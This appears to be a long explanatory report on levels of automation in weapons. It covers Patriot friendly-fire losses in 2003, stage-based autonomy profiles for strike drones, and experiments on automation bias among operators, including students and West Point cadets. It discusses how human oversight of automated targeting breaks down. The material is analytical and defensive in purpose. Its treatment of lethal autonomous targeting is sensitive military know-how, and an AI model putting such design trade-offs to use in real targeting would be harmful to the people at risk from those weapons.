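An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

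### Mode, training, identification and software

The Defense Science Board found a complex chain of failures in these incidents, but often had too little data to establish exact causes. It criticized the Mode IV electronic identification system, which "performed very poorly". Exercises had already revealed the weakness, and the board was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also reported that crews had positively identified too small a share of aircraft in past exercises. The batteries had weak links to other air defense units, so a crew that doubted its own screen often had little other information to check it against.

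The software was also at fault. Hawley reported in 2007 that earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but that developers did not fully correct the problem and crews did not learn about it in training. Developers assumed that operators would catch such errors, and no test checked whether they could. Better identification signals might have saved the Tornado, which the radar had detected but the system had misclassified. They would have helped less with the F/A-18, because the battery was firing at a missile that did not exist.

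Crew training was too shallow for a job that was mostly supervising a computer. Army investigators criticized "rote drills", and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley called the result automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. Psychologists have also studied it in laboratory experiments.

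Hawley had warned of this in 1992, so he had a personal interest in explaining the accidents this way, but the Defense Science Board separately reached similar conclusions about the operating mode and the training. It noted that the automatic protocol would have suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

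The automatic mode also had successes. The board judged eight of those nine engagements certain successes and the other a probable one, and no missile caused damage or loss of life among the coalition. Friendly aircraft made up two of the eleven targets at which US batteries fired, or 18 percent, which Hawley's report called unacceptable. The same two losses come to about one in 20,000 coalition flights. The first figure indicates how far a crew should trust a decision to fire, and the second indicates the danger to a pilot on one flight. Neither is enough to judge whether the losses were worth the missiles stopped, since nobody knows how many of those missiles crews would have hit in semi-automatic mode.

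### Crews after 2003

The Army's 2003 briefing recommended that crews operate Patriot manually and avoid "autonomous fire units". In air defense that phrase can mean a battery cut off from its headquarters, so the warning may concern isolation as well as software. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get authorization, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after that. According to Hawley, the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot in January 2017.

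The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army then tried moving decisions out of the two-person control van and into a larger coordination center at battalion headquarters, similar to the combat information center of an Aegis ship. More people can catch more errors, though the Vincennes crew had misidentified an airliner while working in such a center. Several years after the invasion of Iraq, mistaken shots like those made there were, in Hawley's words, "still all-too-frequent" during an operational test of software meant to correct the problems.

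By 2017 crews were learning to question the computer's classifications, but the Army had not lengthened their training much and still reassigned people before they became experts. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He also objected that officials considered little more than "a warm body" at the controls enough to meet the requirement for "positive human control." By his reasoning, a battery's level of autonomy depends partly on its crew's expertise, so two batteries in the same operating mode can have different levels.

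Hawley did not want to abolish the automatic mode. Operators who insist on checking everything may be overwhelmed in a mass ballistic missile attack, and he also regarded too little trust as a failure. He wanted crews to learn from experience when the system deserves trust, which takes longer than learning a drill.

There is little comparable public evidence from the wars since 2022. The first Patriot batteries reached Ukraine in 2023, six years after Hawley's account, and their crews face aircraft, drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles together, a mix that the Defense Science Board had expected. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aircrew survived. This accident does not by itself show which mode the ship was in, since human approval did not prevent the 1988 accident. The reported shift toward human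 monitoring in the US targeting doctrine of April 2026 would give people roughly the job that Patriot crews had in automatic mode in 2003.

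## Separate levels for separate stages of an attack, from 2000

The model that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000 rates the automation of the work leading up to a decision separately from the automation of the decision itself. It can therefore distinguish between errors that a level based only on who authorizes the shot would miss. When a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, its software had already labeled the aircraft a missile. Aboard the Vincennes in 1988, the crew got an airliner's altitude wrong even though the computer had it right. Both errors came before anyone decided to fire.

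### Four stages

The model divides a task into acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Acquisition covers sensing and sorting raw data. A camera that an operator points by hand has a low level of automation, a radar that lists its contacts in order of priority has a higher one, and a radar that hides the contacts its software classifies as unimportant has a higher one still. Analysis means working out what the data show, for instance by predicting where a vehicle will be in a minute. The predictor that Verplank laid over delayed pictures from an undersea vehicle automated this kind of work.

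The ten levels of 1978 mostly describe the deciding stage. Acting means carrying out the choice. The model's example is a photocopier, which may leave a person to sort the pages by hand or sort, collate and staple them itself. Wickens and Parasuraman had already used similar stages in a 1998 study of air traffic control. The stages follow a simplified picture of how people think, in which they perceive, interpret, choose and respond.

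An autonomy profile gives a system a separate level for each function or stage instead of one level overall. The collision-avoidance system in airliners, which is at level 4 on the 1978 scale, would rate high for acquisition and analysis, since no pilot could measure the other aircraft's closing speed by eye. It would rate moderate for the decision and low for the action, which it leaves to the pilots.

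### How to choose the levels

Automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", according to the abstract of the 2000 paper, so a designer picks a provisional level for each stage and evaluates how it would affect the human operator. The primary criteria are mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on), complacency, and the loss of skills through disuse. Secondary criteria include the reliability of the automation, the harm that a wrong decision or action could do, and how easily the automation fits with the rest of the system. If a level fails on any of these, the designer adjusts it and re-evaluates it.

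When a drone follows a suspected rocket launcher down a forest road, software that keeps the truck in the picture frees the operator to watch for people nearby, which favors a high level of automation. But an operator who has stopped watching the truck closely may not notice that it spent ten minutes in a farmyard, where another truck could have taken its place. The designer might therefore keep the automatic tracking but have the system mark each time it loses sight of the truck.

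For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues accepted high levels of automation for acquiring and analyzing information if the system proved reliable. They wanted automation of decisions to go no further than suggesting an option, except where the risks were low. Many people would give the same advice about weapons. Under that advice, a machine would recognize targets and a person would approve the strike.

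The paper claimed to offer "an objective basis" for these choices, which is too strong. Its criteria give a designer things to measure but no way to weigh, say, a 20 percent cut in workload against a slower response when the software fails. Two designers with the same measurements could reasonably choose different levels.

### Four jobs at one control station

A US research project soon tested separate levels with operators of uncrewed aircraft. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) describes a simulated control station for several aircraft, with separate levels for allocation (which aircraft takes which task), route planning, imagery analysis and weapon control. Each job could be manual, fully autonomous or somewhere in between. The developers built the station on existing mission-planning software that could already do such work without an operator, so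 the intermediate levels were harder to design.

The motive appears in a contract abstract that closely matches the project, posted on Inknowvation, a site about small-business research awards. Several programs aimed to have one operator control more aircraft. But research indicated that operators who only watch may be unable to step in effectively, and that their workload can jump when they have to take over. The proposed remedy was to keep giving the operator meaningful work and vary the levels as the workload changed.

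These four jobs are functions, and they don't correspond one-to-one with the four stages. Allocation and route planning are mostly decisions, imagery analysis is mostly analysis, and weapon control combines a decision with an action. Each job also includes all four stages. A route planner, for example, must collect data on fuel and threats before it can propose a route. Operators can use a profile by function to see which jobs they have to do, while designers can use a profile by stage to see where in a job a person exercises judgment.

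The Air Force Research Laboratory used the station for years afterwards. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes an experiment in which participants assigned new imaging tasks to aircraft and then rerouted the aircraft, with each job automated at either a low or a high level. They finished both jobs faster when the levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. Participants reported a light workload, so the researchers repeated the experiment with more and harder tasks. Participants again performed better on several tasks when the levels were similar, and when the levels were mixed they acted on false beliefs about what the automation was set to do. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 made the same kind of error.

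A designer who builds an autonomy profile by picking the ideal level for each job may produce a combination that operators can't remember, and Ruff and Calhoun warned that the confusion could cancel the benefit of a lighter workload. They also asked what makes levels equal across jobs. If software offers three possible allocations and three possible routes, both jobs are nominally at the same level, but a person can compare three short lists of aircraft at a glance, while comparing three routes past enemy radars may take minutes.

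The project's other idea was to change the levels during a mission. In one experiment, the software adjusted the automation level for image analysis according to the operator's performance on five types of task. People performed better than with a fixed level and preferred it. However, the system tended to raise the level and keep it there, because the level came down only if scores fell, and high automation improved those scores. The researchers then made it easier for the level to fall than to rise, which helped. A later comparison with 24 participants found no significant difference in performance between changes tied to performance and changes made at set times. Some of the gain may therefore come from variety, which keeps people attentive, though a study that small could easily miss a modest difference.

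*Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance* (Miller, 2013) tested a trigger that gave more weight to important tasks. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the weighted and unweighted triggers, but the automation surprised participants less with the weighted one. The thesis came from the same research circle, with Calhoun on the committee, so it is not an independent check on the laboratory's other findings.

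Operators could also set the level themselves. In one experiment, highly extraverted participants tended to choose a level at which the software went ahead unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones tended to choose a level at which it waited for their consent. Ruff and Calhoun report that the correlation was very strong. Consent is level 5 on the 1978 scale and veto is level 6, and weapons lawyers treat the step between them as a major boundary. The task was image analysis in a simulator, and people might choose more cautiously with a live missile.

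The U.S. Air Force has described a future in which airmen and machines pass control of tasks, and even of entire vehicles, back and forth as circumstances change. A profile of levels would then apply only at a particular moment, and an accident record would need to show which levels were in force and whether the crew knew them.

### From stages to targeting steps

The four stages fit the six steps of the targeting process only roughly. The table below uses the truck example to show the main stage in each step and some of the other work that step includes.

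| Targeting step | Main stage | Other stages inside the step |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Acquiring information | Deciding which road to search |
| Fix | Analyzing it | Moving the camera for a better view |
| Track | Acquiring information | Predicting where the truck will leave the trees |
| Target | Deciding | Estimating who is nearby and what each weapon would do |
| Engage | Acting | The missile's seeker finds and recognizes the truck again |
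| Assess | Acquiring and analyzing | Deciding whether to strike again |

The F/A-18 that a Patriot missile destroyed in 2003 shows why the overlap in the engage step matters. Launching the missile was an action, but the missile then selected its own target in flight. A profile that gave the engage step a level only for action would leave out this acquisition and analysis.

A full account would give every stage of every step its own level, or 24 levels for one strike, which is too many for a treaty or a briefing slide and probably too many for a crew. Designers can still use the grid to look for stages that nobody has assigned to a person. In the truck example, the choice of road in the find step may well be one of these. A commander who thinks of it as sensor work may leave it to the search software without noticing that it determines whose vehicles come under suspicion.

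### The profile of a strike drone

A drone might recognize targets itself but need approval to fire. Its designers could grade each of the four stages of an attack from 1 to 5. At level 1 a person does the work, and at level 2 a person does it with the machine's help. At level 3 the machine does it and a person must confirm the result. At level 4 the machine does it and a person may override it, and at level 5 the machine does it and nobody can override it.

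The table compares this machine, drone A, with two variants. With drone B, a human analyst identifies the vehicle using software that outlines shapes in the picture. With drone C, an analyst still identifies the vehicle, but the drone decides whether to strike, and nobody can overrule it before launch.

| Stage | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 4 | 4 | 4 |
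| Analyzing it | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Deciding | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Acting | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.75 | 3.25 | 3.75 |

If officials grade a weapon by who approves the shot, drones A and B get the same grade, since both need a person's consent. They differ at only one stage, identifying the vehicle, which software does in drone A and an analyst does in drone B. If drone A's software mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher, the operator receives a proposal to destroy a launcher. With drone B, this would happen only if the analyst made the same mistake.

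Averaging the levels separates A from B, but it gives A and C the same level. Drone A asks a person before every launch and drone C never does. They also fail in different ways, because a person identifies drone C's target, but the drone may then fire at a real launcher while a school bus passes beside it. Four stages with five levels each give 625 possible profiles but only 17 possible averages, so many different profiles share an average.

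Psychologists often merge stages and levels into a "degree of automation", which rises when any stage moves to a higher level or when automation extends to a later stage. This lets researchers pool experiments on very different machines and ask whether people cope worse with failures as automation increases. Kaber, who had studied intermediate levels with Endsley in the 1990s, questioned how useful stages and levels were in design. Wickens (2017), who helped to create the stages, replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the degree-of-automation model in some ways and elaborating it in others could meet some of these concerns.

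A single degree of autonomy can safely rank two systems only when one is at least as automated as the other at every stage. Drone C ranks above drone B by this test, but drones A and C can't be ranked this way because A is more automated in analysis and C is more automated in deciding. Giving priority to the later stage would rank C higher, which seems right if the main worry is machines that choose to kill, but not if it is misidentification.

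### Counting steps

A simpler kind of score counts the steps that a weapon performs alone. The 2017 article in The Strategist that called Patriot "one-third autonomous" counted three: defining a class of targets, selecting a target and engaging it. The author left out takeoff, landing and navigation, reasoning that nobody wants to ban autonomy in them. Existing naval and anti-tank mines scored two-thirds, the same as Phalanx, because they too select and engage targets. To be fully autonomous, a machine would also have to define its own class of targets, and the article's example was Skynet from the *Terminator* films.

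The count is easy to understand, and it draws attention to the writing of target criteria, which the ten levels of 1978 leave out. But it gives every step the same weight. Drone A scores one-third because people define its targets and approve its shots, while software identifies the targets. A gun would also score one-third if a person identified the target by marking one particular boat and a computer then decided when, and whether, to shoot.

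Mines and the Phalanx gun get the same score, although a crew can press "Abort" on the gun and nobody can stop a mine that a ship has just triggered. The author recognized that the button allows human control but doesn't guarantee it, since the crew may be distracted, dead, or overwhelmed with data. On a five-step scale, the gun would score 4 and the mine 5 at the engaging stage, a difference that a yes-or-no count can't show.

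The author used the count to compare possible rules for a ban. A rule that a person must confirm every engagement would outlaw Phalanx, C-RAM and existing mines, unless states exempted defensive weapons. The author proposed instead to require at least one person somewhere in the three steps, which is close to the Dutch government's view that people can keep control by setting the targeting criteria. The author argued that states with advanced technology would be more likely to accept this rule. It would permit every real weapon the article discusses, so they would have little reason to refuse. The author also thought it prudent to involve two or three people when time allows.

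Even the step of defining the target class is becoming harder to score. Designers of older mines chose an acoustic signature that an inspector could in principle read. Developers of a system trained on images choose thousands of labeled pictures of launchers, and the software works out which features matter. The developers have defined the class in one sense, but they may not be able to say whether it includes a lorry carrying a long load.

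### What the approver knows

The advice to automate analysis but leave the decision to a person is most appealing when there is too much for people to examine. If 1,000 vehicles use the forest roads in a week and 10 are launchers, an analyst who spends 30 seconds on each vehicle needs more than eight hours. Software that recognizes nine of the launchers and mistakes 2 percent of the other 990 vehicles for launchers cuts the list to about 29, which the analyst can examine in under 15 minutes.

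About 20 of those 29 are innocent vehicles. The chance that a lorry is destroyed is the chance that the software flags it multiplied by the chance that the operator then approves the strike. If operators examine the pictures afresh and catch three in four mistakes, the 20 wrong strikes fall to 5. If they see only a map symbol marked "launcher", they have no grounds for refusing and may approve all 20. The decision stage is at level 3 in both cases. The software misses the tenth launcher, so the operator is never asked about it.

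Human approval in drone A is useful only if the operator can still do some of the analysis, which requires the original pictures, time to look at them, and the training to tell a launcher from a lorry. Even with all three, automation bias can lead the operator to accept the system's identification without checking it. Designers could also lower the analysis level to 3, so that a second person must confirm each identification before anyone discusses a strike. That would take very little time with 29 alerts a week, but it might be impossible during a mass attack.

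*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) offers some support for keeping people in charge of the shot. In its experiment, a computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release, which is almost the same division of labor as in drone A. The researchers compared this arrangement with manual control and full automation. Tracking errors were highest under manual control, and in a monitoring task pilots responded faster under partial automation than under full automation. The researchers concluded that pilots should keep control of the final release. These measures show how well people fly and stay alert, but not whether a pilot would reject a target that the computer had misidentified, which matters more for drone A.

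### Decisions made before takeoff

A profile also depends on when the analysis starts. In 2019 Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, followed a conventional air strike through the six steps to show where people make the decisions. The pilot flew at night through heavy cloud and rain to attack a military compound with satellite-guided bombs.

Before takeoff the pilot received a package with the target's description and coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians, recommended weapons, aim points and a weather forecast. To "find" the compound, the pilot flew to coordinates already in the navigation system. To "fix" it, the pilot relied on the aircraft's systems and the planners' earlier work and did not look for the building. Lawyers and other specialists had already judged whether the strike was lawful. The onboard computer suggested the best moment for release, the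 pilot authorized it, and the bombs guided themselves. Cloud could then hide the result from the pilot.

The decision to release the bombs was at level 3 on the five-step scale, the same as in drone A. The pilot used little independent judgment in consenting, although this was an ordinary crewed aircraft and no software had recognized anything. Ekelhof argued that control was spread across the military organization, among intelligence officers, lawyers, planners and the pilot. Many states and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a standard with no agreed definition. If they consider only the last person to press a button, the compound strike may fail their test, while a drone that asks an uninformed operator for consent may pass.

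Spreading the work among many people can leave nobody able to act on new information. The planners estimated civilian harm from what they knew about the compound before the mission. If a family had moved in that evening, the planners would no longer have controlled the weapon, and the pilot could not have seen the family through the cloud. A profile of the whole operation would still show human judgment at nearly every stage, even though nobody who could stop the bomb would have known about the family.

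The compound was also stationary, so the specialists had time to study it. Nobody could prepare such a package for a truck that a drone first detected four minutes ago. Planners can still set the criteria, the search area and the permitted weapons in advance, but the software or a person looking at the image has to identify the vehicle as a launcher during the flight.

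## Experiments on operators at different levels, 1999 to 2026

Psychologists have tried to measure whether a person working with software would notice its mistakes, such as identifying a timber lorry as a rocket launcher. Since the 1990s they have run simulator experiments, mostly on students, to compare how people cope with more or less automation. These experiments commonly measure how well the person and computer perform together while the automation works, how well the person takes over when it fails, how heavy the workload feels, and the person's situation awareness.

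### A control task and a telerobot

For *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had thirty people control a simulated process that changed as they worked. Each level of automation assigned the four functions in Kaber and Endsley's list, from monitoring to carrying out the chosen action, to the person, the computer or both. The automation failed several times, and the participants had to work without it.

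Performance improved most when the computer carried out the chosen action, but only while the automation worked. After a failure, people recovered worse if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Similarly, an operator who has let software steer a drone for an hour must find out where it is pointing before taking over.

Performance was significantly worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone, so a middle level of automation can be worse than the levels on both sides of it. When the computer selected the option, performance hardly improved, but participants had a lighter workload and better situation awareness. This runs against the common fear that people lose track of a situation once a computer decides. Participants may have had more attention to spare for the displays.

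Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) then studied a simulated telerobot for handling nuclear materials, similar to the undersea arm that Sheridan and Verplank had in mind. With more automation, people tended to do better in routine work and reported a lighter workload, but their situation awareness fell. When the automation failed and they had to control the robot by hand, they tended to do worse the more automated the system had been.

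### Eighteen experiments pooled

A 2014 meta-analysis combined these two experiments with 16 others, from fields including aviation and process control. The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the researchers used ranks. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and again by result, then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Tau ranges from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. If three levels of automation, in ascending order, rank 1, 3 and 2 for performance, two of the three pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33.

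The table shows the average tau for each measure and the values for the two experiments above. A positive tau means the measure tended to rise with automation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Control task, 1999 | Telerobot, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | +0.64 | +0.32 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | +0.03 | −0.41 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 | +0.80 | −0.78 |
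| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | +0.60 | −0.63 |

On average, more automation helped operators while it worked but made them perform worse when it failed. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. The evidence is strongest for routine performance. The result for workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and the one for situation awareness barely met it (p = 0.049). The analysis gave conditions the same rank if they did not differ significantly, so a large effect in a small experiment could count as no effect.

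The last two columns differ widely, although Kaber and Endsley worked on both experiments. The 1999 workload figure also fits poorly with that paper's finding that people had less to do when the computer selected the option. Both can be right, because the finding concerns one function, while tau is calculated across all the levels, ranked in a single order. Recovery in 1999 had almost no relation to a level's rank, but it clearly depended on whether people had kept carrying out the actions.

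The researchers also looked for a point at which breakdowns start to harm performance more. Six of the experiments compared automation that gathers and analyzes information with automation that also chooses an action, and their average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once the computer chooses for them. They advised designers concerned about such failures to keep operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

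This is the best laboratory support for letting machines analyze while people decide, but it is limited. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1. The same research group ran both, and some of its members also worked on the meta-analysis. In one of the two, people had trouble taking over only after using the most automated of three aids, but they showed complacency and automation bias with all three.

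These experiments also tested only one kind of failure, in which the automation stopped and people had to do its job by hand. When Patriot misidentified a British Tornado as a missile in 2003, the system was still working, and the crew needed to notice that a classification presented as certain was wrong.

### Retargeting Tomahawk missiles

The US Navy planned a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that commanders could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, some of them circling until a target appeared, and an operator would then have to choose which missile to divert. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested how much a computer should help with that choice.

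The participants were 64 University of Virginia undergraduates from a class on human-machine interfaces. Each had about 90 minutes of training, including six practice sessions, and passed a quiz that six other students failed. In the test, each student received a printed table of missiles and targets showing which missiles could reach a newly discovered target and how much time was left to redirect each one. The student circled a missile while a classmate timed the decision with a stopwatch.

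Every student did this once without advice and once with it. The advice consisted of circles beside three candidate missiles, shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best. An algorithm calculated the fit from the time to impact, the priorities of missile and target, and how long the missile could keep circling. For half of the students, the scenario included intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account, which made its recommendation wrong.

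The students decided significantly faster with advice (p < 0.001), even when it was wrong and the intelligence in front of them contradicted it. Overall, advice made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.222), but students who received wrong advice were correct significantly less often than those who received right advice (p = 0.024).

Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the aid probably induced automation bias, but acknowledged that their test did not establish cause and effect. Isolating the bias would have required comparing wrong advice with no advice on the same problem. The students with wrong advice also had an extra piece of intelligence to consider, so some of their mistakes may have come from a harder problem. The statistical test was also an odd choice, because it is meant for pairs of answers from the same people, and each student apparently saw only right or only wrong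 advice.

Cummings and Guerlain called the two conditions levels 1 and 2 on the 1978 scale, but these labels don't clearly fit. Even without advice, the computer had already found the missiles that could reach the target, and the shaded circles, which marked a best option, resemble level 4 more than level 2. Operators were given the target, so the experiment tested advice about which missile to use. Sharkey nevertheless cites it in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* against programs that select targets for a person to approve.

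In the autonomy profile Cummings and Guerlain chose for their next prototype, the computer would find the usable missiles by itself (level 7), and the operator would choose among them without a recommendation (level 1). They planned to reconsider the recommendation once they knew more about how people make the choice. This was a sensible use of weak evidence for a weapon that had no experienced operators yet, because the only drawback of leaving out the advice was some loss of speed.

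Cummings and Guerlain describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Pilots given accurate advice did better than pilots given none, but pilots given wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended displays that show the state of the aircraft instead of telling the pilot what to do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

Besides following wrong advice, people can miss an event when the computer fails to raise an alert. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared people with and without an aid on the same events. Where the aid made no error, people with it responded accurately 88.67 percent of the time, against 83.68 percent for people without it. The comparison also showed that the aid itself caused people to miss events, and that general complacency could not explain the misses.

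The value of such an aid depends on how often it fails. If an aid raises accuracy by five points on the events it handles correctly and lowers it by forty points on those it gets wrong, it improves average accuracy as long as it errs on fewer than one event in nine. But the average counts all errors equally, even though a drone crew's gain might be finding a few more launchers and its loss killing a few lorry drivers.

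### West Point cadets and AI advice

Armies now use AI to suggest targets, and the United States reportedly used one such system, Maven, to speed up its strikes on Iran in 2026. Few experiments have studied military participants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe their findings in *What is Human in Judgment?* as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

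In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. The two sides' aircraft differed in the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice pictures, each cadet judged ten more, with a time limit of ten or seven seconds and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds the cadet then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. The computer randomly made the recommendation right or wrong, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

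Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. These people were drawn from a 2022 survey by Horowitz and Kahn, which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. On the easier pictures with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 percent of trials and cadets in 3.9 percent. About half of the advice in those trials was right, so the rates for wrong advice alone are roughly twice as high, at about 18 percent for the public and 8 percent for the cadets in a regression.

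Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, though they say they cannot prove it. Skill at the task is another possible explanation. In the practice round the public got 52 percent right, close to chance, while the cadets got 77 percent, and people who cannot tell two aircraft apart have good reason to rely on a teammate's judgment. The regression adjusted for practice scores, but these came from only five pictures, which is a crude test of skill. The cadets also all attended one American academy, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar.

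The study also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from a computer. It reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which suggests that cadets are as prone to this as the other group. That figure is doubtful because only about half of the trials had correct advice, so it implies that people turned down about nine in ten correct recommendations. It more likely includes people who had already given the right answer and so had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the computer from confidence in one's first answer.

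The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of cases when their adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. They did so about as often with an AI adviser (6.5 percent) as with a human one (6.1 percent). Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a trusted colleague, which also misled the air warfare adviser on the Vincennes.

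These results are encouraging about young officers but add little about levels of autonomy, because every participant worked at the same level. Each person judged the picture, heard the advice and judged again. The order matters because an operator who forms an opinion first has something to compare with the computer's answer, whereas an operator whose screen shows a symbol marked "launcher" from the start does not. If software flagged 20 innocent lorries, the cadets' rate would mean changing a correct judgment to a wrong one in about two cases. That rate can't be applied to operators who never made a judgment of their own.

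### From students to crews

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis, and Air Force personnel who were new to the task took part in another. The other three used experts, and the researchers found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off between routine performance and recovery. Three experiments are too few to rule out a difference, but Du, Niu and colleagues (2019) also concluded, in *Performance, workload, and situation awareness in manual and automation-aided rendezvous and docking*, that automation can harm highly experienced operators. In their analysis, automation affected spacecraft docking through workload and situation awareness.

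Trained crews know their job better than students do, so they should need advice less and notice bad advice sooner. But they have also seen the system give right answers hundreds of times. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' adviser was wrong half the time, and no army would field such a system. A crew whose software errs once in a thousand alerts might be less likely than a cadet to catch the error.

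Laboratory sessions are also short, and failures come quickly, whereas Patriot crews could go months without seeing one. None of the 18 experiments let people experience a failure during training, although earlier research had found that doing so affects how people work with automation. Better training might therefore remove some of the harm seen in the laboratory, but the boredom of a real watch would add harm that a one-hour session cannot reproduce.

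Time pressure may also make people rely more on the computer. The clearest figures come from a medical study, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), in which people estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples with help from an AI. Their reliance averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully). Their confidence barely changed. The increase is small, and reading tissue samples is very different from air defense, but a similar effect in weapons operators would be a concern for designers.

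The display can matter as much as the level of autonomy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded from case studies that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. The report is not independent of the cadet study, because Kahn co-wrote both, but its conclusion is consistent with Sarter and Schroeder's advice about displays.

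### Does the evidence support a cut-off?

Evidence that errors rise sharply at a certain level would support a ban on weapons above it. The obvious place to look is between approval and veto, levels 5 and 6 on the 1978 scale, but neither the Tomahawk study nor the cadet experiment compared them. The Air Force Research Laboratory's experiments on uncrewed aircraft showed which of the two some people prefer, but not which lets fewer errors through.

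The meta-analysis draws a different line, between automation that provides information and automation that makes choices. This distinction is based on two experiments about taking over manually, so it is of limited use for weapons. If Patriot's computer fails during a ballistic missile attack, even an alert crew cannot aim the interceptors manually. The distinction is more relevant to a drone, because its operator can still fly it and look for a truck.

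Bias also appears well below either line. The students who chose the wrong Tomahawk were only given advice, which they were free to ignore. A rule that a person must approve every strike would have permitted that arrangement. Such a rule may still be worth having for legal or moral reasons, for instance because it leaves someone responsible for the decision, but those reasons do not come from the laboratory results.

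The experiments give some support to rules about how people and computers work together at a given level, such as having operators record their own judgment before they see the computer's. To test a cut-off between levels, researchers would have to give trained crews the same rare misidentifications, with realistic time limits, both when the crew must approve each shot and when it can only veto one, and count the wrong shots.

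## Autonomy levels in US military roadmaps, 2000 to 2011

The Pentagon began using levels of autonomy to plan which aircraft to build. In 2000 the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which oversees weapons programs across the services, wanted a way to measure autonomy for its Fixed Wing Vehicle Initiative. The Air Force Research Laboratory responded with a scale of ten Autonomous Control Levels (ACL). The scale then appeared in the Department of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002), one of a series of documents that set out the military's hopes for uncrewed systems over the following 25 years.

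### A measure for managers

Bruce Clough, an engineer at the laboratory, explained the scale's purpose in a 2002 paper called *Metrics, Schmetrics!* The scale had to be simple enough for senior managers to grasp from a couple of briefing slides, cover past, present and future aircraft, and be detailed enough to show what research spending had achieved. The 1978 levels would not have worked, because they mostly describe who makes a decision and would not have shown improvements in the aircraft.

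The roadmaps' charts give only a short label for each level. The examples below use the search for a truck that carries a rocket launcher to illustrate one interpretation of those labels.

| Level | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remotely guided | A pilot on the ground flies the drone |
| 2 | Real-time health and diagnosis | The drone reports that its engine is overheating |
| 3 | Adapts to failures and flight conditions | It keeps flying after a control surface jams |
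| 4 | Onboard route replanning | It finds its own way around a storm |
| 5 | Group coordination | Three drones each search part of the forest without colliding |
| 6 | Group tactical replanning | One drone crashes, and the others divide up its area |
| 7 | Group tactical goals | A commander asks for the launcher, and the group plans the search |
| 8 | Distributed control | The group does this without a leader |
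| 9 | Group strategic goals | A commander asks the group to stop rocket attacks in the region, and it decides what to look for |
| 10 | Fully autonomous swarms | Large numbers of drones do all this without direction |

Clough assigned levels using a more detailed chart, which starts at 0 for a remotely piloted vehicle. Its four columns (observe, orient, decide and act) come from the "OODA loop" of the Air Force strategist John Boyd. An evaluator compares what the aircraft can do with the description in each column. The columns closely resemble the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, so a single ACL number likewise hides differences between stages.

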